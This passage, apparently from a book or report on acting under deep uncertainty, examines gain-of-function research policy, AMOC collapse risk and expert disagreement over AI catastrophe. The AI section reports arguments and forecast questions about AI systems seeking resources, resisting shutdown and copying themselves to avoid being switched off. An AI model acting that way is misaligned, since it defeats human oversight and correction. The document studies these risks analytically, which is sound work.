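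In January 2017 the White House science office issued guidance for federal departments. In December the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted its own framework, ending the pause after just over three years. An agency such as NIH first had to identify a proposal as likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. HHS then reviewed the risks, the benefits and the researchers' ability to work safely, and the agency decided whether to fund the project. Only a handful of projects reached the HHS review.

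The pause had stopped the funding unless officials granted an exception, whereas the review let research go ahead unless someone recognised it as dangerous, in which case the applicants had to justify it. The review therefore depended heavily on officials or researchers recognising dangerous proposals. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that HHS define its terms more clearly so that agencies would refer proposals consistently. HHS had not done so by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

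The public could not easily judge how well the review worked. GAO found that HHS told other parts of the government how many projects involved certain higher-risk pathogens and how it handled the risks, but did not share this information more widely. Project-by-project review is attractive when projects differ as much as Gryphon found, but outsiders have little reason to trust it if they cannot see what the reviewers approved or why.

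In May 2024 the White House science office merged the 2017 guidance with older rules on research that could be misused into one policy. Researchers would first check their own proposals against the policy's categories, their institutions would review them, and the most dangerous would need approval from the funding department. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump ordered its replacement the day before.

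### Covid-19 and the politics of risk

Scientists and intelligence agencies disagree about whether the virus that causes Covid-19 reached people from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that this debate drew policymakers' attention to gain-of-function research and led to talk of new regulations. In early 2025 members of Congress introduced one bill to ban federal research grants to institutions that do some gain-of-function research, and two to create an independent board to approve high-risk projects.

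The dispute over Covid-19's origin made laboratory accidents a political issue, but the answer would be weaker evidence of how likely such accidents are than either side tends to assume. Suppose fifty laboratories had done dangerous experiments for twenty years. If each had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic in any year, as Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate, the chance that none of them would have done so is between 37% and 90%. Proof that Covid-19 came from an animal would therefore hardly count against their estimate.

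Proof that Covid-19 came from a laboratory would be stronger evidence, because it would make very low estimates of accident risk hard to believe for laboratories in general. But Fouchier's estimate applied only to his own laboratory. Researchers might also have collected the escaped virus from animals and never altered it, in which case a ban on gain-of-function experiments would not have prevented the pandemic. Some people also think a laboratory accident caused an influenza epidemic in 1977, but nearly forty years later Fouchier wrote that nobody yet knew what had happened.

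Covid-19 exposed a limit of the official assessment. Gryphon had found that the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, in their natural form, had very little chance of causing a pandemic. Four years later, a related virus caused one. British planners had also used SARS as their model for a new coronavirus, with worse consequences.

### From suspension to ban

In May 2025, Trump ordered the White House science office to write a stricter policy and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. In July, NIH announced that it was suspending funding for 40 experiments (Reason, 2025). The molecular biologist Richard Ebright, a long-standing critic of the research, called the order a "major step". Other critics were disappointed that it did not ban the funding outright.

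The ban came fourteen months after the order, in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. The policy lists seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or treatments, changing which species it infects, and reviving an extinct agent. The government will not fund an experiment that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if it could also have serious consequences for society.

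If an experiment only "could potentially" produce such an outcome, the government may fund it after review. The researcher must submit a full assessment of risks and benefits and a plan for keeping the experiment from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. A new independent board then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the funding agency decides.

Researchers now bear the burden of proof from the start. Before applying for funding, they must state in writing whether their work falls into either category, and their institution must certify the application. When researchers state that their projects raise no concern, the board can audit up to a quarter of those statements. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

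The policy covers only federally funded work, though officials are considering rules for private research. NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), gives agencies 90 days to set up the board and 120 days to issue detailed guidance. Projects already flagged as potentially dangerous must stay paused until both are in place.

### The case for the ban and the objections

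In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) argued that dangerous gain-of-function research can endanger American lives and national security. He also promised independent assessment of other risky projects and said that NIH would keep supporting science that protects public health. The policy's own justification is that in some clear cases the possible benefits do not outweigh the possible risks. Neither document includes an estimate of the probability of an accident.

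Lipsitch and Inglesby had made a more detailed argument in 2014, though only for a pause. They argued that money for a dangerous experiment could fund safer influenza research instead, so an agency should count only the benefit the experiment adds beyond that of the safer work. Unexpected discoveries were not enough to justify it, they said, because safer research produces those too. They thought the balance of risks and benefits was clearly unfavourable for experiments that make bird flu more transmissible, but might be different for other gain-of-function research. Lipsitch later wrote in Scientific American that methods for predicting pandemic risk had never identified a dangerous strain before it caused a pandemic. If so, a ban on experiments meant to improve those predictions gives up a benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated.

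ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objected that the ban would stop broad areas of research and hinder the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should instead invest in safer facilities and training. Infectious disease and biosafety specialists raised similar concerns in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

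In effect they argue that the precaution carries a tail risk of its own, since many people could die if a vaccine arrives late in a pandemic. ASM does not estimate how likely that is. GAO's review of the literature found broad agreement that the research is risky and that it has taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, but no such agreement about how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. The objection is strongest for the animal models that Gryphon considered critical, because changing the species a virus can infect is one of the seven listed outcomes. The policy bans such work only if it could also seriously harm society, and it exempts the development of essential medical products. Its effect on this research will depend largely on how broadly the board and the agencies read those conditions.

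The complaint about unclear definitions is harder to answer. ASPR (2026), the HHS preparedness office, describes the policy as a single, clear standard, but ASM calls the line between banned and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest of news coverage, reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the wording will cause confusion.

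ASM is right about this. Suppose a virologist thinks an experiment has a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible. The government can't fund the experiment if that chance counts as a "substantial risk", but can fund it after review if it is only a "non-trivial likelihood", the phrase that defines "potential". The policy contains no number for either phrase, so reviewers may read them as differently as Sherman Kent's colleagues read "serious possibility". A virologist who wrongly declares a project safe may lose five years of funding, while one who abandons a harmless project faces no penalty. Many will probably avoid any experiment that might be judged a substantial risk, so the ban may stop more research than intended.

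The ban may also reduce global risk by less than it reduces American research. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes that a quarter of the dangerous work takes place in the United States. If so, ending the American work would lower global risk by about a quarter, provided that all laboratories are equally safe and nobody elsewhere takes over the work. If some of it moves to countries with weaker safety standards, global risk could rise.

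### What the pauses bought

The 2014 pause stopped a small number of experiments for about three years, left most influenza and coronavirus research alone, and gave the government time to commission an analysis. But estimates of the risk still differed enormously in 2026. By then, officials had replaced the pause with case-by-case review and then with a new policy. A later president discarded that policy, and a ban replaced it. Each change followed a political decision rather than a new probability estimate that both sides accepted. A laboratory planning a ten-year programme could not have relied on any of these rules lasting.

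Better data might have narrowed the disagreement. In their 2015 reply, Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to publish accidents by biosafety level, so that researchers could calculate infection rates for the relevant laboratories. They also wanted laboratories that worked on potential pandemic pathogens to report their accidents openly. Neither request required a dangerous experiment. Three years of systematic reporting could have tested several rows of Fouchier's table, though not the chance of a pandemic. GAO has repeatedly recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including privately funded ones. By December 2025, more than eleven years after the pause began, the government had not acted on that recommendation.

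## Acting before a threshold can be located: climate tipping points

The Atlantic currents known as the AMOC may pass a point of no return decades before anyone sees them collapse. A government could not then stop the collapse the way it can stop funding a dangerous experiment. Nobody knows where that point is, and in the autumn of 2026 scientists were still publishing opposite conclusions about whether the currents had begun to weaken.

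### How the AMOC could collapse

The AMOC carries warm, salty water north near the surface of the Atlantic. In winter the water loses heat to the air, becomes denser and mixes down to depths of about 1,000 metres, a process called deep convection. Dense water then flows back south far below the surface.

*Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks, 2026) describes how global warming could shut down the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC). Warmer air and meltwater from Greenland make the surface water lighter, which weakens convection, the downward mixing of that water. The deep southward flow then weakens, and the current brings less salt north. This makes the surface water fresher and lighter still, which weakens convection further. In models that simulate a shutdown, convection fails within 20 to 30 years. The deep circulation takes 50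 to 100 years to stop, because the dense water already at depth takes about half a century to disperse.

Reversing the warming might not restart the ocean circulation. In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel used a simple model to show that such a circulation could have two stable states. Carbon Brief explains that a circulation pushed into the weaker state would stay there even if the original conditions returned.

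More detailed models have given conflicting answers. According to *Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models* (2022), most of them have only one stable state, although there is limited evidence that they are too stable. *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2023) reports the first tipping event in a state-of-the-art climate model and concludes from observations that the real AMOC is heading the same way. Insurance Journal's *Europe’s Warming Ocean Current ‘Unlikely’ to Collapse This Century* (2025) reports that scientists at the UK's Met Office and the University of Exeter examined 34 models and found no complete collapse in any of them. In these models, winds over the Southern Ocean kept pulling deep water up, which sustained a weaker current. But when modellers extended their simulations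 to 2300, the deep circulation vanished in every model under the highest emissions, and in at least one model under every emissions scenario.

Part of this conflict comes from the word "complete". The AMOC does not completely collapse in the extended simulations either, because a shallow circulation survives. But Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks point out that this shallow circulation carries no heat to the far north, and that Europe's climate would be the same as if the whole AMOC had stopped. A minister who hears that no model shows a complete collapse should ask what is left of the circulation and when the simulations ended.

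Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks also ask whether the circulation now collapses too easily in the models. Some models warm too much in response to greenhouse gases, and direct measurements do not yet show a significant decline in the circulation. They say this should be checked, but don't claim that the models are probably too unstable.

### Whether it is already weakening

Oceanographers have measured the whole flow of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) continuously only since 2004, with instruments strung across the ocean at 26 degrees north. Rahmstorf and Caesar (2026), in *The balance of evidence indicates a slowing AMOC*, calculate that the flow fell by about 1.9 million cubic metres a second over twenty years, against an average of about 17 million. At that rate it could fall to about 10 million by 2100, close to the level at which a shutdown is probably already under way. But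 the flow varies a lot from year to year, and even without a real trend, chance would produce an apparent one this large about 17% of the time.

They therefore compiled eleven records, most of them indirect, based on measures such as sea temperature and salinity. All eleven show a decline over their full length, and six of the declines are statistically significant. This is fairly persuasive, but several records rely on models to infer flow from heat or salt, so they could share an error. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from similar indirect evidence.

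Proof that the AMOC was weakening would not show that it was going to collapse. *Critical ocean physics on the edge of AMOC instability* (Börner, von der Heydt and Bastiaansen, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether the expected weakening would be a temporary response to warming or the start of tipping.

Some researchers have tried to estimate the threshold or the date. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* used statistical warning signs in past data to predict that the circulation (AMOC) would tip around the middle of the century, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109. That range assumes the underlying model is roughly right, which is much of what the experts dispute. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* cites an estimate that the AMOC would collapse at about 4°C of global warming, with a range from 1.4°C to 8°C. It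 adds that whether the AMOC collapses may also depend on how fast the planet warms, in which case no single temperature marks the threshold.

### What the experts said when asked

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, questioned 52 scientists in 2005 and 2006 about the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) and several other tipping points, including the loss of the Greenland ice sheet. They defined each event precisely. The definition for the AMOC included a permanent end to convection in the Labrador Sea and a fall of at least 80% in the deep flow out of the Nordic seas. They asked how likely each event was to be triggered, or to become inevitable, under three warming paths up to 2200.

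Each expert gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure. An expert who could not say whether the chance was 10% or 30% might still be sure it was below 50%. A computer checked the answers for consistency, and the experts could revise them after seeing everyone's results.

Nine of the 52 experts declined to give any probabilities. Of the 22 who considered the AMOC, 16 gave a range and four thought probabilities inappropriate. The other two said a shutdown would not be dangerous, because general warming would overwhelm the local cooling. Across five tipping points, a third of the ranges spanned at least 50 percentage points.

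Kriegler and colleagues averaged the lower and upper figures separately with a linear pool, which still works when many of the lower figures are zero. To be cautious, they also let each expert's weight vary from zero to double its normal value and reported the lowest result. They compared the experts' AMOC answers with earlier interviews of 12 specialists, some of whom had thought a shutdown possible and estimated its probability.

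| | Warming below 2°C | 2–4°C | Above 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMOC shutdown by 2100, range across the interviewed specialists who thought it possible | 0–20% | 0–60% | 5–95% |
| At least one of five tipping points, lower bound with equal weights | 10% | 36% | 69% |
| The same, lower bound with varying weights | 0% | 16% | 56% |

The figures in the bottom two rows are minimums, and almost all the corresponding maximums were close to 100%. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *The odds of tipping* (2009), a press release about the study, nevertheless gave the 16% minimum as "a one in six chance". The sample may also lean towards worried scientists, since taking part was voluntary.

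These estimates are twenty years old, but their pattern could still have informed a government's decision. Above 4°C of warming, even the lowest estimate in the top row is 5%, the worried group's figure in the running example. If the potential loss were large enough, the experts' disagreement would then hardly affect the decision to take precautions, whereas below 2°C it might determine that decision. Governments also influence emissions, and therefore which column of the table applies.

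In its most recent full assessment, from 2021, the IPCC expects the AMOC to weaken this century and states with medium confidence that it will not collapse abruptly before 2100, according to the Met Office's *Climate change*. Medium confidence is not a probability. When a member of the House of Lords asked in September 2024 about economic planning, the British government replied that the IPCC had found an abrupt collapse "unlikely", according to Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* (2024). On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" could mean a 30% chance or a 0.1% chance, which would call for very different policies.

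### Different governments, same literature

In 2025 Iceland's government put a possible AMOC collapse before its National Security Council as a potential existential threat (Withers and Jacobsen, 2025, *Iceland sees security risk, existential threat in Atlantic Ocean current's possible collapse*). Britain cited scientific reports that an abrupt collapse this century was unlikely, and said it was putting more than £81 million into research on climate tipping points. Norway's environment ministry wanted more research before deciding whether to classify the AMOC as a security risk (Withers and Jacobsen, 2025).

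Different readings of the science explain little of this. The Icelandic Met Office's *Nordic report on the impacts of a AMOC tipping urges stronger mitigation* (2026) also describes the AMOC stopping as unlikely, though possible at relatively low levels of warming. Officials in Reykjavik and London may have different estimates in mind, but neither government has published one that would show the difference.

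Exposure probably matters more. Iceland's climate minister, Jóhann Páll Jóhannsson, said sea ice could disrupt shipping and extreme weather could severely damage farming and fishing, which are central to the country's economy. Britain's economy is more varied, but a collapse would also severely cool Britain and Norway, so exposure can't be the whole explanation.

The rest of the difference seems to come from the countries' decision rules. Jóhannsson said Iceland could not wait for definitive research before acting, whereas Norway made more research a condition of its decision. But Iceland's first steps, which were to put an item on a council's agenda, tell ministries to coordinate and appoint a working group, cost little. Even a tiny probability of losing most of a country's farming and fishing would justify these steps on expected value alone, so they do not show that Iceland followed an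 unusually cautious rule. Three countries are too few to separate these causes from domestic politics.

The official reading of the science can also change quickly. In October 2024 British ministers said recent papers on the AMOC offered "a range of views" and did not significantly update the IPCC's assessment (Parallel Parliament, *Climate Change*, 2024). Jones complained in *My Q to HMG on AMOC collapse* (2024) that the ministers clearly had not read the papers. By 28 April 2026 the government acknowledged evidence of an "increased likelihood" of major weakening or loss of function of the AMOC this century (Parallel Parliament, *Climate Change*, 2026).

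The next day, Iceland's Climate Council sent its minister a memorandum. *Iceland’s Climate Council warns AMOC collapse demands action now* (Thorsson, 2026) reports that the council expects the AMOC to weaken by about half this century and says nobody knows how much more weakening it could withstand. The council warned that monitoring would probably confirm a collapse only after it was too late to prevent it. It asked for much faster emissions cuts, a formal risk assessment and an analysis of the economic effects. It also asked the government to explain what the national security classification means in practice, which was a fair request because the classification alone commits nobody to spending money or changing a plan.

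Iceland's own emissions are far too small to affect the AMOC, so it can reduce the probability of a collapse only by persuading other countries. It can do more to limit the damage. Arctic Portal's *Iceland receives strong support for AMOC initiative at Nordic ministers meeting* reports that Nordic ministers responded well to Iceland's proposal for joint monitoring and preparedness planning.

### Scenarios without probabilities

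A matrix like the one in Britain's risk register scores likelihood within a fixed period, which suits tipping points badly. Suppose the AMOC has a 20% chance of passing its tipping point in the next 75 years, spread evenly. The chance of passing it in the next five years is about 1.5%, which would score 3 out of 5. But the chance of a full shutdown within five years is practically zero, which would score 1. An official who scored the shutdown would keep the risk at the bottom of the chart until long after anyone could prevent it. The probability also depends on future emissions, so even a perfectly informed expert would have to assume a policy before giving a single figure.

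A storyline avoids these difficulties by describing one physically plausible future and its causes without an estimate of how likely it is. Arnell, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) published six storylines for the years up to 2100 in *High-Impact Low-Likelihood Climate Scenarios for Risk Assessment in the UK*, deliberately giving none a probability. Under some British guidance, planners were already supposed to consider a "credible maximum" scenario for major investments, but few such scenarios were available except for sea-level rise.

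In the AMOC storyline, the collapse begins in 2030 and reaches its full effect by 2050. Britain is then 5°C to 6°C colder than it would otherwise have been. Summer rainfall falls by 25% to 35%, winters become wetter in the north and drier in the south, and sea level rises faster. Engineers can put these figures into their own models to test whether a reservoir or a heating system would cope.

This collapse is much faster than the one Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks describe, which takes 50 to 100 years, so it is best used as a severe test. The storylines also leave out effects on Britain from abroad, such as failed harvests in countries that export food. In the University of Reading's *UK's worst-case climate risks laid bare for lawmakers* (2025), Arnell says the extremes "aren't predictions, but they are plausible".

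Without probabilities, a government can't use the storylines to decide how much to spend, and different storylines can require opposite preparations. In another of the six, the world warms by well over 4°C. A housing ministry would spend on cooling to prepare for that, but on heating to prepare for an AMOC collapse. Insulation helps with both, and the set is probably most useful for finding measures like this. To choose between heating and cooling, ministers still need some idea of which future is more likely.

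### Adaptation pathways

Planners have used extreme sea-level scenarios more than the other kinds. Arnell and colleagues give the example of the Thames Estuary 2100 Plan, which the Environment Agency published in 2012 to manage flood risk in and around London to the end of the century and beyond. Its planners used the H++ scenario, the official credible maximum for coastal infrastructure. Under an approach called an adaptation pathway, they could prepare a sequence of options and move along it as the sea rose, so they did not have to build for H++ at once.

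The planners first list the options in order. On the Thames, the early ones are to maintain and raise the existing defences, and a new barrier is one of the large works that could follow. They work out how much sea-level rise each option can handle. They also choose indicators, such as the sea level itself and the condition of the walls, that show when an option is nearing its limit. Finally, they set a decision date for the next option:

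decision date = date of need − time to plan and build

Suppose, with invented figures, that in 2026 the existing defences can cope with another 60 centimetres of sea-level rise and a new barrier would take 25 years to plan and build.

| Rate of rise | Defences reach their limit | Latest decision date | Rise by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm a year | 2086 | 2061 | 35 cm |
| 2 cm a year | 2056 | 2031 | 10 cm |
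| 3 cm a year | 2046 | 2021 | Already too late |

If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, the government can wait 35 years before starting work on the barrier, and may never need it if the rise slows. But the trigger for starting work has to depend on the speed of the rise as well as the level. If the trigger were fixed at 35 centimetres and the sea rose by 2 centimetres a year, it would reach that level in about 2043 and leave less than 13 years for a 25-year job. The planners therefore need to recalculate the start date at every review.

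The third row is plausible. In the worst sea-level storyline from Arnell and colleagues, the sea rises by up to 2.2 metres by 2100, an average of about 3 centimetres a year. It would probably rise more slowly at first, which gives some extra time, but governments that project today's rate forward could easily set the decision date too late.

A government can also shorten the lead time. If it designed the barrier and reserved the land now, reducing the remaining work from 25 years to 15, the decision date in the third row would move from 2021 to 2031. The early work would cost much less than a barrier, and the government would lose only that money if the sea rose slowly.

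### When the warning comes too late

The method works for the Thames because the sea rises gradually and people can measure it well before it overtops the walls. It works less well for preventing an AMOC collapse. Suppose the AMOC would otherwise pass its tipping point in 2060, and the world needs 30 years to cut emissions far enough to prevent this. Governments would have to decide by 2030. If the trend and natural variation at 26 degrees north stay as they are, the measured decline should also become statistically significant in about 2030. Even then, scientists would know only that the flow had fallen, not how close it was to the threshold. If the tipping point were in 2045, governments would have had to decide by 2015.

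Better indicators would help only if they gave earlier warning. In the model that Börner and colleagues studied, the AMOC recovered when surface water in the North Atlantic was getting denser and collapsed when it was getting less dense. They suggest using this to detect the onset of tipping, but by then it may be too late for a policy that takes decades to work. Research like Britain's is most valuable for prevention if it narrows the range of possible thresholds soon, and ministers would get more from it if they decided beforehand which findings would change their policy.

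Governments therefore can't wait for a trigger before cutting emissions, the way space agencies wait for one before planning a mission against an asteroid. They have to decide how much to cut while estimates of the probabilities still vary very widely. As Weitzman argued about extreme warming, that decision may depend mostly on the possibilities with the least evidence. This removes one common reason for waiting, the expectation that clearer evidence will arrive in time, but it doesn't establish how much to spend.

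Triggers are more useful for limiting the damage. If convection failed throughout the North Atlantic and the Nordic seas, governments might have about fifty years before the deep circulation stopped. That is long enough to build sea walls, redesign heating systems and change what farmers grow, though the climate scientist Bill Hare doubts that such measures would be enough. "I don't know how we would prepare for an AMOC collapse," he said at an Icelandic event during the 2026 UN climate summit (Drugmand 2026, *Collapse of a Key Ocean Current System Could Be Locked In*).

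Some of the cooling could also arrive well before the fifty years had passed. In a separate storyline from Arnell and colleagues, only the subpolar gyre, a circular current south of Greenland, collapses. The collapse cools Britain by up to 2.5°C, and they assume that this too takes only 20 years.

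## How far experts disagree about AI catastrophe, and why

The researchers who questioned climate scientists about the AMOC gave all of them the same definition of a shutdown. AI experts often publish a "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, but they have no shared definition of doom. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean human extinction, while others also count the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The highest figure Axios reports is 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun at less than 0.01%.

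### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

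The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Panel members most often expected this to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method to survey 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of these at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. They still put five risks above 10% if practical precautions were taken.

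Some individuals give higher figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

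| Who | Outcome | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| The same, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
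| Saeri and colleagues' panel, average for the likeliest risk | Over a million deaths, a loss above $100 billion, or comparable harm | Late 2030 | 21.5% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction | 2036 | Over 10% |
| Irving | Everyone dies | Depends on the next 2–10 years | About 50% |

The Delphi figures are higher than the institute's largely because the Delphi study sets a lower threshold of harm. It counts a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe even if nobody dies, and that is a hundredth of the loss in the running example. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that some harms at the same level may not be equally bad. The 24 risks also overlap, so adding their probabilities together would count some harms more than once.

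The institute's smaller event is a better comparison. The institute's experts placed about a quarter of that event's probability before 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 15% by then. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 21.5% to a single kind of risk, with a much higher threshold for deaths. The two panels still disagree, but by far less than a comparison of their estimates for "catastrophe" suggests.

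### How much depends on the question

Changing one part of the question at a time shows how much each part matters. The 2022 figures are all medians from the institute's forecasting tournament.

| Change | Who answered | Before | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From extinction to the death of over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | AI experts, 2022 | 3% | 12% | 4 |
| The same change | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 2.13% | 6 |
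| From 2030 to 2100, with slow progress | AI experts, 2026 | 0.08% | 2% | 25 |
| From slow to rapid progress, by 2100 | AI experts, 2026 | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| From AI researchers to the audience at a Harvard event | Two separate groups | 5% | About 50% | 10 |

The last row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The organisers of the Harvard event asked their audience almost the same question before it began. People who come to an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, but the slightly different wording and advances in AI since 2023 could also account for differences between the two groups' answers. The researchers' median was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high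 figures. A journalist could therefore accurately report that AI researchers put the risk at 5% or at 16%.

Some of the highest estimates are also conditional. Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports that David Krueger, who helped to set up the British institute, considers extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Someone could accept that prediction and still think a catastrophe unlikely, because such AI may take longer to build.

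Experts disagree even when they forecast the same outcome by the same date. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a quarter of them gave 0.25% or less and another quarter gave 12% or more.

### Two months of argument in 2023

Tournament participants argued for months, and the organisers paid for persuasive reasoning, but few participants changed their minds. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for worrying. The institute therefore tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report on it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

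Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI took part in the project. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read background material, argued online and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

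The median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Little of this small change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously.

The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the roughly 170-fold difference between the final medians is a poor measure of how far experts disagree in general. The more useful result is that the gap barely closed even though each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so more explanation would probably not have helped much.

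The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong before humanity died out, and that killing everyone is hard even for a very capable AI. They also gave little weight to theoretical arguments without real examples. The concerned group replied that nobody knew how to make a very capable AI reliably pursue its developers' goals, and that competition would make companies careless. They also expected AI systems with almost any goal to seek resources and resist being switched off, because both would help them achieve that goal.

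Both groups were reasoning about a series of steps, but one considered what would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, and the other what would have to go right for it to survive. If extinction requires five independent failures, each with an even chance, its probability is about 3%. If survival instead requires five independent successes with the same odds, the probability of extinction is about 97%. The steps are not independent in practice, since a society that handles one problem well will probably handle the next one better. But the example shows how people who are equally unsure about every step can reach very different estimates of the risk.

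The groups' worldviews also contributed to their disagreement. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from the extinctions that followed humans' arrival on most continents, and expected humanity to do badly once something more intelligent existed.

Yet the two groups agreed more closely on other questions. Both put the chance that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%. The concerned group saw a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would do severe harm within a thousand years, where severe harm included extinction, halving the population or making people very unhappy. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much time there is to prepare,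 which matters to a government deciding whether to wait.

### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their estimates of the long-run risk. A good crux is reasonably likely to be answered either way, and its answer would change those estimates substantially. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 questions and collected forecasts on the most promising.

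| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Leading alignment researchers change their views | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their views | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
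| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the rows do not add up exactly. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the question about self-copying AI was the best at bringing the groups closer together, but they expected its answer to reduce a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

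Low estimates should move little on average, because a person's estimate today should equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates she might hold later. If a sceptic at 0.1% thought she had a one-in-five chance of ending up at 1%, that possibility alone would add 0.2% to the average, so her estimate should already be at least 0.2%. A government shouldn't expect any single test to settle the matter, though a surprising result could raise a sceptic's estimate tenfold, as the first row of the table shows.

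The concerned group would also become much less worried if alignment researchers changed their views, whereas the sceptics would become more worried if superforecasters did. Rosenberg and colleagues think that when someone people trust changes their mind, people probably take it as a sign of new evidence. This is sensible, but it means each group may be waiting for its own experts to change their minds.

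On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Less than a year earlier, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of these problems by 2040. But by the participants' answers in 2023, success in mathematics should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. If anything, the concerned group expected it to make them slightly less worried.

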